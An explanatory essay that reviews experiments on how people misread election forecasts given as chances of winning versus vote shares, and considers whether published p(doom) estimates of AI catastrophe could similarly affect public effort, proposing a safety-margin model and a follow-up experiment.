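Elections are unusually well suited to testing how readers interpret a published forecast, because forecasters often publish the same prediction both as a chance of winning and as a share of the vote. Experimenters can show each format to a different group and compare the conclusions they draw.

To convert a forecast vote share into a chance of winning, or the reverse, a reader must know how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get m% of the vote in a two-candidate race, and the possible results form a bell curve around m with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ percentage points. The chance of winning is then Φ((m − 50)/σ), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If m is 55, the chance of winning is 87% when σ is 4.4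 and 69% when σ is 10.

### What readers concluded from each number

The best-known experiments are in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020). In the first, 4,151 members of a US survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race. Candidate A agreed with them on most policies and was better qualified than candidate B. Some participants saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The share varied at random between 45% and 55%, which the researchers matched to chances between 13% and 87%. Half of those who saw a share also saw a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points.

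Participants then estimated A's share of the vote and chance of winning. These are the average answers for the most favorable forecast.

| Participants' estimate | Saw "55% of the vote" | Saw "87% chance" |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the vote | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| A's chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, a lead of 29 points. The matching vote share forecast showed a lead of 10 points. People who saw that forecast estimated the lead about right, but thought the candidate had close to an even chance of winning.

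Some readers mistook the chance of winning for a share of the vote, as though an 87% chance meant 87% of the votes. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Coincidence explains little of this, because only 0.6% of those who saw only a vote share gave an answer that close to the matching chance. But the mistake doesn't explain most of the exaggeration. If 8.6% of the people who saw "87%" made it, leaving them out would lower the group's average from 64.6% to about 62.5%.

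It doesn't help much either to suppose that people were estimating the share A would get *if* A won. That share would be about 56% with the spread the researchers used.

A vaguer confusion between the two measures was more common. Across all groups, 38% of participants gave the same number for A's vote share and A's chance of winning, although for 17% of participants that number was 50. Westwood and colleagues suggest that many people think of elections in terms of vote share by default, even when asked about the chance of winning. That would help explain why both groups put A's chance so low.

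### What it means for a format to mislead

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment contradicted the paper's argument because it found that people who saw chance forecasts were underconfident. Silver was right about estimates of the chance of winning, since readers who saw "87%" answered 69.9%, 17 points too low. Pew Research Center's summary of the research, *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018), concedes that the study does not show chance forecasts leading voters to overestimate a candidate's chance of winning.

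The paper's case depends on two other measures, the inflated vote share and participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how certain they were that A would win or lose. Those who saw the chance of winning rated their certainty 7 points higher than those who saw the share of the vote, and the gap was wider when A was ahead. No rating on that scale is correct for an 87% chance, so the result shows that format affects certainty but not which group was closer to the truth. People who saw the share underestimated A's chance by 27 points, so some extra certainty would have been warranted.

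Which format misleads more therefore depends on what the reader needs to know. The error in conveying the size of the lead was 9.6 points with the chance format and 1.5 with the margin format, while the error in conveying who is likely to win was 17 points with the chance format and 27 with the margin format.

Which format's worst error is larger depends on the scale. With the researchers' spread, a candidate expected to get 64.6% of the vote would be almost certain to win, so the chance format's estimate of 64.6% is equivalent to overstating the chance of winning by about 13 points, less than half the margin format's 27-point error. Measured in votes, the chance format's error is larger. Its estimate is nearly ten points above the forecast share, while the margin format's estimate of a 59.6% chance corresponds to about 51% of the vote, four points below the forecast.

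The Annenberg School for Communication's news release about the study is titled *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*. It contrasts forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning in 2016 with the idea of her getting 60% of the vote. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts that year had her at about 53% of the vote, so the release contains much the same mistake the participants made.

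A reader who sees "87%" and answers "70%" may understand the forecast but doubt it. Westwood and colleagues note that the true error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report, and that many forecasters had given Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that there is too little data to judge how well anyone forecasts presidential elections. If they are right, the 17-point error shows only how far readers' answers were from the forecast, and nobody knows how far either was from the true probability.

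### Did the two forecasts match?

The paper's formulas suggest that "55% of the vote, plus or minus 2" and "an 87% chance of winning" describe different situations, although the comparison assumes they describe the same one.

The researchers simulated 20 surveys and calculated both numbers from them. For the chance of winning, they used the standard deviation σ, which must be about 4.4 points to give 87%. For the margin of error, they divided σ by the square root of 20, which gives about 1 point, then multiplied by roughly 2.1 to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points. That interval describes how precisely the 20 surveys together measure the average, though a reader would naturally take it to mean how far the election result could be from 55%. A range for the result consistent with the 87% chance of winning would be about plus or minus 8.7 points.

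The table shows how much this matters. In every row the expected share is 55%.

| 95% range for the result | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| ±2 points | Over 99.99% |
| ±6 points | 95% |
| ±8.7 points | 87% |
| ±20 points | 69% |
| ±40 points | 60% |

Taken literally, the margin of error shown to some participants meant that A was almost certain to win, so an average answer near 60% was about 40 points too low for them, not 27. Participants who saw no margin of error could not calculate the chance from the forecast alone, so the size of their error depends on an assumption about polls that the experimenters never told them.

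The main findings hold despite this problem. The answer of 59.6% would make sense only if the result could easily be 40 points away from the forecast, and expecting 64.6% of the vote from an 87% chance would make sense only if one allowed for an error of about 25 points either way. Polls shortly before a two-candidate election are much more accurate than that, so both groups were wrong on any sensible assumption. The mismatch also makes the difference in certainty more striking, because some of the people who felt less sure of the result had seen the forecast that, taken literally, was stronger.

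The mismatch does undermine any exact ranking of the two formats. Displaying the margin of error had no effect on participants' judgments, so changing the interval would change the correct answer without changing participants' answers. An experimenter could therefore make the margin format look better or worse just by choosing a different interval.

### Basketball, betting and a jar of marbles

Urminsky, Shen and Nero, a separate team, found the same pattern in *High Chances and Close Margins* (2018) and dealt with several of these difficulties. People treat a chance forecast as more favorable to the likely winner than the equivalent margin forecast, which the paper calls the chance-margin discrepancy.

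Their first study used FiveThirtyEight's forecasts during the 2016 campaign and involved 1,244 people in five waves. Participants saw the forecast in one format and estimated what it was in the other. Those who saw Clinton's chance of winning, which averaged 75%, guessed that the site predicted she would get 60.6% of the vote, when its forecast was 52.5%. Those who saw her vote share guessed that the site gave her a 59% chance of winning, when it gave her 74%. Participants were asked about the website's prediction, not their own, so distrust of forecasters can't account for these errors. This makes distrust less likely to explain all of the similar errors in the Senate experiment.

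The national vote doesn't decide a US presidential election, so the two Clinton forecasts were only roughly equivalent. Basketball forecasts avoid this problem. For four professional games in October 2017, 221 people saw either each team's chance of winning or the expected difference in points. Those who saw the chances overestimated the points difference in all four games. Those who saw the points difference underestimated the favorite's chance in every game except the closest, in which the favorite had a 54% chance and a one-point advantage.

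The format of a forecast also affected betting. In the next study, 418 people saw a forecast for an upcoming game and divided $5 among bets on either team and cash to keep, knowing that five of them would be paid. Each dollar bet on the winner returned $3. When the favorite had a 91% chance of winning (a 14-point advantage), people who saw the chance of winning bet $2.39 more on the favorite than on the underdog, and people who saw the point advantage bet $1.62 more. In a close game, the format made no significant difference.

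At those odds, a dollar bet on the favorite returned $2.73 on average, so betting all $5 maximized expected winnings. The chance format made people more confident, and the larger bets they placed were better by this measure.

Professional traders may also respond to forecasts of the chance of winning. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model overreacted to partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. According to Westwood and colleagues, the odds of a Republican victory on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped slightly. Financial experts doubted that this was noise, since little else was happening at the time. However, traders could see the same partial counts, so some may have overreacted to them independently of the model.

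The most rigorous study used a jar of 99 marbles, some red and some green. The number of red marbles was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and a statistician drew 20 marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next. If i of the 20 draws are red, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the jar holds j red marbles is proportional to (j/99)^i × (1 − j/99)^(20−i). These probabilities give the exact expected margin and the exact chance that most of the marbles are red.

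| Red marbles in sample of 20 | Expected lead of red over green | Chance that most are red |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 67% |
| 12 | 18 | 81% |
| 13 | 27 | 91% |
| 14 | 36 | 96% |

The 197 participants saw the statistician's figures in one format, but not the samples, and estimated them in the other format, with a bonus for accuracy. In all four cases, those who saw the lead underestimated the chance of winning, and those who saw the chance overestimated the lead. Here the two forecasts were strictly equivalent, and the instructions contained everything needed to convert them. The study shows that the discrepancy doesn't depend on a flaw in the election model or on loyalty to a party. It doesn't show carelessness, because few people could do the conversion in their heads.

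The cause of these errors is less clear. Urminsky and colleagues suggest that readers' two estimates may be consistent with each other but rest on a mistaken picture of how outcomes vary. The averages from the Senate experiment fit that idea well. People who saw the forecast vote share expected 56.5% of the vote and a 59.6% chance of winning, which together imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. People who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6% of the vote and a 69.9% chance, which imply about 28 points. Both groups answered as if elections were very unpredictable, but people who give the same number to both questions would produce a similar result without picturing any distribution.

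The same researchers have found the discrepancy repeatedly. *High Chances and Close Margins* (Shen and Urminsky, 2019), a longer version of the work, reports five studies with 2,486 people and nine replications with another 2,420. A later draft has six studies and 12 replications and extensions, with more than 6,400 participants in total.

### The French election of 2022

An independent experiment confirmed these findings in a real election with more than two serious candidates. For *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,934 people in the days before the first round of the French presidential election. The team had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Participants saw either no forecast or some combination of three versions of a forecast by The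 Economist: each candidate's expected vote share, each candidate's probability of reaching the second round, and a verbal description of that probability.

People who saw only the vote shares lowered their estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost 5 points compared with people who saw no forecast, while people who saw only the probabilities raised theirs by a similar amount. Since people generally overestimated the candidates' shares, seeing vote shares brought their estimates closer to both the forecast and the eventual result, and seeing probabilities moved them further away. Probabilities did not help people predict vote shares, and sometimes made their predictions worse. When people saw both formats, the effects on expected shares canceled out.

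The control group is valuable because it can show whether a forecast left people better informed than before. The Senate experiment couldn't show this because it compared the formats only with each other.

Probabilities can apparently make people surer of who will win but less sure of each candidate's share of the vote. Barnfield and colleagues also asked for the highest and lowest share that each candidate might plausibly get. Seeing the probabilities widened that range for Macron, Marine Le Pen and Valérie Pécresse.

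Participants who saw only vote shares or only probabilities were not significantly better than those who saw no forecast at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round. Those who saw both did better and answered faster. The verbal descriptions made little difference to most answers. The improvement from showing both numbers is the best evidence for publishing them together, although in the Senate experiment people who saw both estimated the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only the chance. Messing wrote that this earlier experiment did not necessarily suggest best practices, because nobody yet knew how the explanations around a forecast affect its interpretation. Graphical displays might help too, though Yang (2024) found that adjusting election forecasts for the way people perceive probabilities had little or no effect on average.

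### A voting game with real money

These results don't show that the format of a forecast changes whether people vote. Westwood and colleagues found that about 93% of participants in the Senate experiment said they would vote, whatever they had seen. People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so the researchers built a game in which participants had to give something up to vote.

The game had 1,171 players, who each started with $15. In each of five rounds, the software assigned them to one of two teams. Voting for their team cost $1 and, according to the instructions, raised its chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they answered a poll about their intentions and saw a forecast supposedly based on it. The forecast gave their team's vote share and its chance of winning, both of which were random. The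 vote share was between 40% and 60%. The chance of winning was on the same side of 50% as the vote share, but could otherwise be almost anything up to 90%.

Players voted less as their team's forecast chance of winning moved away from 50% in either direction. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

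In that last result, each point of chance of winning reduced voting by an estimated 0.17 percentage points and each point of vote share by 0.13, which is nearly the same. The estimate for vote share is much less precise because the shares stayed within 10 points of even. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 0.5 percentage points per point of vote share to a small increase.

But if players had understood how much a lead in votes matters, a point of vote share should have had a far larger effect than a point of chance of winning. In the Senate experiment, 5 points of vote share corresponded to 37 points of chance. At the game's rate, 37 points of chance would reduce voting by about 6 percentage points, or 1.3 for each point of vote share. The data rule out an effect that large. So players reacted much less to vote share than to the equivalent chance, though the game can't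 show that they ignored it altogether.

A bigger limitation of the game is that every player saw both numbers, which often differed. Pew Research Center gives the example of a team with 56% of the vote and a 63% chance of winning. A sensible player would concentrate on the second number, because it is the team's probability of winning. The experiment therefore shows which number people use when they have both. It doesn't compare people who see only chances with people who see only vote shares, which is the comparison an editor needs when deciding what to publish.

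It is also unclear that players who didn't vote made a mistake. Voting cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a vote paid for itself only if it had at least a 25% chance of deciding the result. In an evenly matched group of about 32 where everybody else votes, the chance of breaking a tie is roughly 14%, so a vote earns back about 58 cents on average. Players who cared only about their own earnings would not vote, but those who also cared about their 15 teammates would, because the expected gain to the whole team is about $9. Both kinds of player have less reason to vote when the odds are lopsided, because a tie is then less likely. By that standard, the chance forecast gave players useful information and they responded in the right direction.

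*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* makes a related criticism of experiments like this.

That 2024 paper describes a hypothetical study in which voting costs a participant 25 cents whoever wins, and the computer draws the result from the forecast. Participants can then do well only by guessing what the researchers have in mind. Players in the real game had more information, since they were told that voting helped their team. But they weren't told how much it helped or, in the main version, how many other people were playing.

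Westwood and colleagues tested whether group size affected voting in follow-up experiments. In one, 238 players learned that their group had roughly 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 members, and in another, 662 players were in groups of 4 to 21. Group size made no difference to voting in either, although a single vote matters far more among 4 people than among 500. In the small groups, the stated chance of winning again affected voting. Players seem to have relied on a rough sense, based on the odds, of whether their vote could matter.

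### Does a close race bring out more voters?

In a standard model of voting, which the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968, a person votes if P × B + D > C. Here P is the perceived chance of casting the decisive vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast mainly changes P. Someone who votes out of duty will turn out whatever the odds, so an effect found in a game played for money could largely disappear in a real election.

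Studies of real turnout give mixed results. Westwood and colleagues found that in US election surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. They controlled for whether people had voted before, but people who expect a landslide may differ in other ways. A natural experiment in France gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Turnout was 12 percentage points lower in overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out. However, exit polls leave much less doubt about the winner than an 87% forecast, which still allows a one-in-eight chance of an upset.

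In field experiments, researchers can change what people believe about a race and then check whether they voted. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls that indicated either a close race or a comfortable one. People revised their beliefs, but their turnout didn't change. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between the polls people received and their turnout. The researchers warn that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. This is a concern with mailings, because nobody can tell who read them.

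Biggers, Hendry and Huber came to the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They also criticize earlier field experiments that compared a message about closeness with a different kind of message, because the wording itself may have affected turnout. According to Westwood and colleagues, an earlier version of this research found that telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards had no effect. Attention may explain part of the disagreement, since a caller knows the other person heard the message.

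These trials varied how close the race looked but did not compare the chance and margin formats. Anyone who infers an effect on turnout from the format experiments has to assume that changing the format affects perceived closeness as strongly as a telephone call does, and in the same way.

### The dispute over 2016

Westwood and colleagues suggested that chance forecasts may have helped Donald Trump defeat Clinton. Oleg Urminsky, whose own studies had found the chance-margin discrepancy, rejected that conclusion. In a pooled analysis of four studies with 854 people, the forecast's format had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote (p = 0.13). A sample that small could easily miss an effect big enough to matter in a close election, and intentions are a weak measure when nearly everyone says they will vote. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand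 Them* says the bias is unlikely to change major voting decisions but may affect how much time and money people give to political activism.

Urminsky also argued that the effect is self-limiting. In a close race, the choice of format hardly matters because both formats give similar impressions. In a lopsided race, the impressions differ a lot, but a great many voters would have to stay home to change the result. The weakness in this argument is that voters decide whether to vote before anyone knows how close the race will be. In 2016, forecasts gave Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, and she then lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7, Wisconsin by 0.8 and Florida by 1.2.

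The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested how to reconcile Silver's criticism with the paper. A reader might reduce a 75% chance to 65% and still picture a landslide, while seeing an eight-point lead as nearly a toss-up. If turnout depends on whether the race feels like a toss-up, chance forecasts could reduce turnout even among people who underestimate the favorite's chance. Silver fairly replied that this relied on assumptions the researchers had not tested, and that real readers see forecasts with headlines and commentary attached. The marble and basketball studies support Grossmann's account of how readers interpret forecasts, but the field evidence on whether those interpretations affect turnout is unsettled.

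Lower turnout changes who wins only if it hurts one side more than the other. In the voting game, players voted less both when their team was likely to win and when it was likely to lose, so forecasts would not have changed the margin if their audience had been split evenly between the parties. Westwood and colleagues argue that the audience was uneven, because the websites that published chance forecasts had mostly left-leaning readers.

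Suppose that each candidate has 50 of every 100 voters, that 30% of Clinton's supporters and 20% of Trump's follow chance forecasts, and that a 70% forecast keeps 3.4% of those followers at home. Clinton loses 0.51 votes and Trump loses 0.34, which moves the margin by 0.17 points. That is slightly less than the gap in Michigan and much less than the gaps in the other three states. A 90% forecast would double the effect, but only if people give up a real vote as readily as they gave up a $1 vote in an online game.

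## Whether the election findings apply to AI risk

If an 87% chance of winning can make an election look settled, a published p(doom) might make the future of AI look settled too. The argument has four premises:

1. People who see a chance forecast picture a more lopsided contest than people who see the matching margin forecast.
2. People make less effort to influence a contest that looks lopsided.
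3. A p(doom) is a chance forecast, and forecasters could publish a margin instead.
4. People who read a p(doom) are in much the same position as voters.

If all of these claims are true, researchers who publish a p(doom) discourage the work that would lower it. The election research gives good evidence that probability forecasts make contests look lopsided, and weaker evidence that this reduces effort. The two claims about AI are the most doubtful.

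### A safety margin for AI

The strength of an AI system's safeguards can be modeled as a number that must exceed some threshold to prevent a catastrophe. The safety margin, m, is the amount by which the safeguards are expected to exceed it. If the true amount is normally distributed around m with standard deviation σ, the risk of catastrophe is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The same formula converts a vote share into a chance of losing.

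| Risk of catastrophe | Margin, in standard deviations | Risk if the margin grows by 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.1% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 8.4% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 17.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 46.0% |
| 99% | −2.33 | 98.7% |

Small changes in the margin make a large difference to the risk. For example, an extra 0.8 standard deviations cuts it from 20% to 5%. With the spread in the Senate experiment, a candidate with a 90% chance of winning would expect 55.6% of the vote. Someone who misread a 90% chance of surviving AI in the way participants misread the candidate's chance of winning would think the safeguards had a much larger margin than they do.

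The risk depends only on the ratio of m to σ, so different situations can produce the same p(doom). Suppose the safeguards need a score of 100. An expected score of 106.4 with a standard deviation of 5 gives a 10% risk, and so does an expected score of 125.6 with a standard deviation of 20. In the first situation, engineers could cut the risk to about 0.5% by raising the expected score by 6.4 points. In the second, they could get the same result by halving the standard deviation, without raising the expected score. A reader who knows only that the risk is 10% cannot tell which project would be better.

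### No vote share behind p(doom)

An election forecaster starts with polls, which measure support in votes, and calculates the chance of winning from them. AI forecasters have no comparable measurement to start from. Converting a 10% risk estimate into 1.28 standard deviations only restates the same judgment in less familiar units.

AI companies' safety policies don't supply a margin either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Crossing a threshold shows that a model has become more able to do harm, but not whether its safeguards are strong enough. Many organizations also use "marginal risk", but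 despite the name, this means the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and developers choose different baselines.

The closest equivalent to an election margin may be the method in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which combines tests of 13 aspects of an AI system's motives, its ability to cause harm and its evasion of monitoring. Even with a good combined score, researchers would need to find the score at which people lose control of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

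Forecasters therefore can't yet replace a p(doom) with a margin. Climate experiments give some idea of how a margin might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay into a fund to prevent a catastrophe. If the fund ended below a threshold, they lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Judged against a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with 30% of those that knew only the range.

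Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of these raised at least $120. With only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 30% to 70% could be chance. A warning that gave a range of $84 to $156 made little difference, with 40% of groups succeeding. A rough safety margin for AI might therefore do little to help companies or countries cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, players cooperated despite uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. For AI, that would make it more useful to learn how much safety is enough than whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone.

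The danger from AI may also have no sharp threshold. *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk* (Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke, 2017) compared two games in which players faced a 90% risk of losing the money they kept. In one, the risk vanished only when the group's contributions reached €120. In the other, it fell steadily as contributions rose. Groups gave an average of €119.8 with the threshold and €87.3 without it. Giving €87.3 left a 24% risk, while the contribution that maximized expected winnings would have left 4.5%. But four of the 11 groups that faced the threshold narrowly missed it and lost their savings, and players facing it took home less on average, €12.4 against €16.8.

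Unlike the election experiments, which changed only how a forecast was expressed, these games changed what players knew about the danger. The games are evidence for measuring a margin, if anyone can, but they don't show that a p(doom) causes complacency.

### Low odds and wide disagreement

In the voting game, people voted less as the odds moved away from even in either direction. Most published odds of an AI catastrophe are below 50%, so a higher p(doom) would usually be closer to even and would encourage effort if the same pattern held. The effect would be small. At the game's rate, publishing 20% instead of 5% would raise the share of people who act by about 2.5 percentage points.

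The direction also depends on what readers believed beforehand. A headline giving a 10% risk could mobilize someone who thought AI was harmless, because accepting that figure would move them closer to even odds. The same headline could reassure the typical attendee in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who started near 50% and would move further from even odds.

Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning discourage voting because they seem conclusive. AI forecasts are unlikely to seem conclusive to anyone who reads more than one, because experts' estimates run from near zero to 99%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares this disagreement to cardiologists reading the same scans and putting the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. A patient given those estimates would be more likely to doubt the doctors than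 to think the outcome was settled.

Such doubt could make people more careful. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large sums at stake. When the odds were ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those who would pay were willing to pay more. But readers can also pick the estimate that suits them, and a developer who wants to build powerful AI can pick LeCun's.

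AI forecasts also lack the feedback that players got after each round of the voting game, though experience may help less than expected. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40. Some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, and this split persisted through 50 rounds. In a climate game described in the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), some groups faced repeated losses as warnings. They contributed more shortly before each possible loss and less afterwards, and were no more successful overall.

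### Voters, labs and states

Unlike a single voter, a leading AI company or a large state can expect to change the outcome by itself, at least a little. The stakes are also much higher, since cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save, on average, about 80 million of the people now alive. The voting game is therefore a better guide to whether a citizen will write to a legislator than to whether a company will delay a release.

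The safety margin gives one reason to expect a similar pattern. In the table above, the same improvement in safeguards reduces the risk by 4 percentage points when the risk is 50%, 1.6 when it is 10%, and only 0.3 when it is 99%. An actor with a limited budget could reasonably do less at extreme odds, just as a voter could reasonably stay home when a tie is unlikely. But reducing extinction risk by 1.6 points is still a very large benefit, so this reasoning can't justify indifference to a 10% p(doom) in anyone who could make such an improvement.

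Powerful people can still treat an outcome as settled. Westwood and colleagues cite James Comey, then director of the FBI, who was certain that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election and therefore felt it was his duty to tell Congress, shortly before the vote, that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. The account doesn't show that a published forecast made him certain. Skill with numbers may not protect experts from the influence of forecasts either. In the voting game, people who did well on a test of probability responded to the odds much as everyone else did.

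The difference in stakes could matter more than any of this. Players in the voting game won or lost $2, while a p(doom) concerns everyone's death. Heard and Rakow (2021) describe research in which people looked up and used probabilities less when the possible outcomes were emotionally charged. If readers respond mainly to the word "extinction", changing the figure from 5% to 20% may have little effect, however it is presented.

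### The aircraft comparison

An alternative prediction is that a 10% p(doom) will alarm people, because they would never accept that risk on a flight. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview, and the interviewer answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2026, Axios published a version in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and admits that the company doesn't know how to make it safe.

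The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". He is right that the evidence differs, but this doesn't make AI look any safer. Most passengers would also refuse to board a plane if its engineers had no data on whether it could fly.

The comparison to boarding a plane is less helpful for deciding what to do. A passenger can avoid the danger by not boarding, but a company that stops building AI is still exposed to what its rivals build. People who feel they can't escape the risk may become fatalistic.

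People's reactions to an AI risk probability could also depend mostly on the comparison presented with it. Westwood and colleagues point out that people know to take an umbrella if there is a 35% chance of rain, but have no such familiarity with a 35% chance of winning an election. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that people needed a good deal of context, including comparisons with other risks, to judge low probabilities of an accident at a chemical plant. A 10% risk seems intolerable when AI is compared to a plane flight. But an operation with a 10% risk of death might seem worthwhile to a patient who would otherwise die, and some supporters of AI see its benefits in similar terms.

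### An experiment to test the predictions

A suitable experiment would need two parts, because real AI forecasts have no margin to show. The first part would test the effect of the odds. Four groups would read an explanation of the danger along with one AI researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, either 1%, 10%, 50% or 90%. These estimates wouldn't have to be invented, since surveys of thousands of researchers probably contain real answers at all four levels. A fifth group would read the same explanation without a number, and a sixth would see 10% together with the aircraft comparison.

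Every estimate would have to cover the same event and time span. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) notes that giving the total risk over a longer period can make people take more precautions, but that whether the effect lasts is an open question. The experimenters should therefore contact participants again after a few weeks.

The main measure would be how much money or time participants give up, such as how much of a $10 bonus they donate to AI safety research. Participants would also say how likely they now think extinction is and how much they think people could do to prevent it, which would help distinguish complacency from fatalism. To detect racing, the study would ask them to divide an imaginary company's budget between safety and faster development after telling them that a rival was close behind.

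If donations were higher at 50% than at 10% or 90%, the election pattern would apply. If they were already high at 10% and rose at 50% and 90%, people would be reacting more like airline passengers. Similar donations at every level would suggest that people were ignoring the number. An average could hide a split like the one McClelland and colleagues found, so the experimenters should also look at the whole range of donations.

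The second part would adapt Hurlstone and colleagues' game to compare formats. After five rounds, each group would see a forecast based on its contributions so far, given as a chance of catastrophe, an expected surplus or shortfall in dollars with a range, or both. The experimenters would draw the threshold from a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 and a randomly chosen center. For a group on course to give $120, a center of $107 would mean a risk of about 10%, $120 would mean 50%, and $133 would mean about 90%. In some groups, one player would control half of the money, to test whether people with more influence respond differently.

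This game would also show whether a drop in effort was a mistake, which the voting game left unclear. An extra dollar in the fund would reduce the group's expected losses by about $4.30 at even odds and by about $1.90 at a 10% risk. Both savings are larger than the dollar contributed, so a group that gave less because 10% sounded safe would be poorer on average.

Ideally, the participants would include AI company staff and legislative aides as well as members of the public, because these groups differ greatly in their influence over the outcome. If half of the participants act at even odds and the effect at 10% is as large as in the voting game, the first part would need about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A survey company could easily recruit that many members of the public, but six groups of AI researchers would require 4,800 people, more than the 2,778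 who answered Grace's survey.

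## Experiments on AI risk and timeline messages to the public

Researchers have tested many warnings about AI on the public, but none of these experiments seems to have given different groups different odds of catastrophe. One varied the date by which AI would take people's jobs, and one set of polls included an argument that quoted experts' odds. The rest compared kinds of message, such as a frightening article and a hopeful one. The experiments help show how much a warning changes people's beliefs, worries, policy preferences and actions, but not whether publishing a 20% risk affects people differently from publishing a 5% risk.

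### Telling people that AI will come sooner

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports an experiment that political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while a control group saw no date. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

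The 2026 date may have been hard to believe. Taken separately, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who saw 2060 worried more about losing work within the next decade than people who saw 2026. That would be strange unless the early date had made the whole message less credible. The difference could also be chance, because a significant effect for one date but not the other doesn't show that the two effects differ.

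The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on policy. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, a comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about 8 percentage points or more.

Audiences may find early dates more believable now. In a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but there is no comparable figure from 2024 to show whether this worry has grown. Menon and Zhang's texts were also about jobs, and an early date for AI that could kill people might provoke a stronger response.

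### How far an argument moves p(doom)

The most direct evidence on whether a short text changes people's p(doom) is informal. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The arguments for AI risk raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

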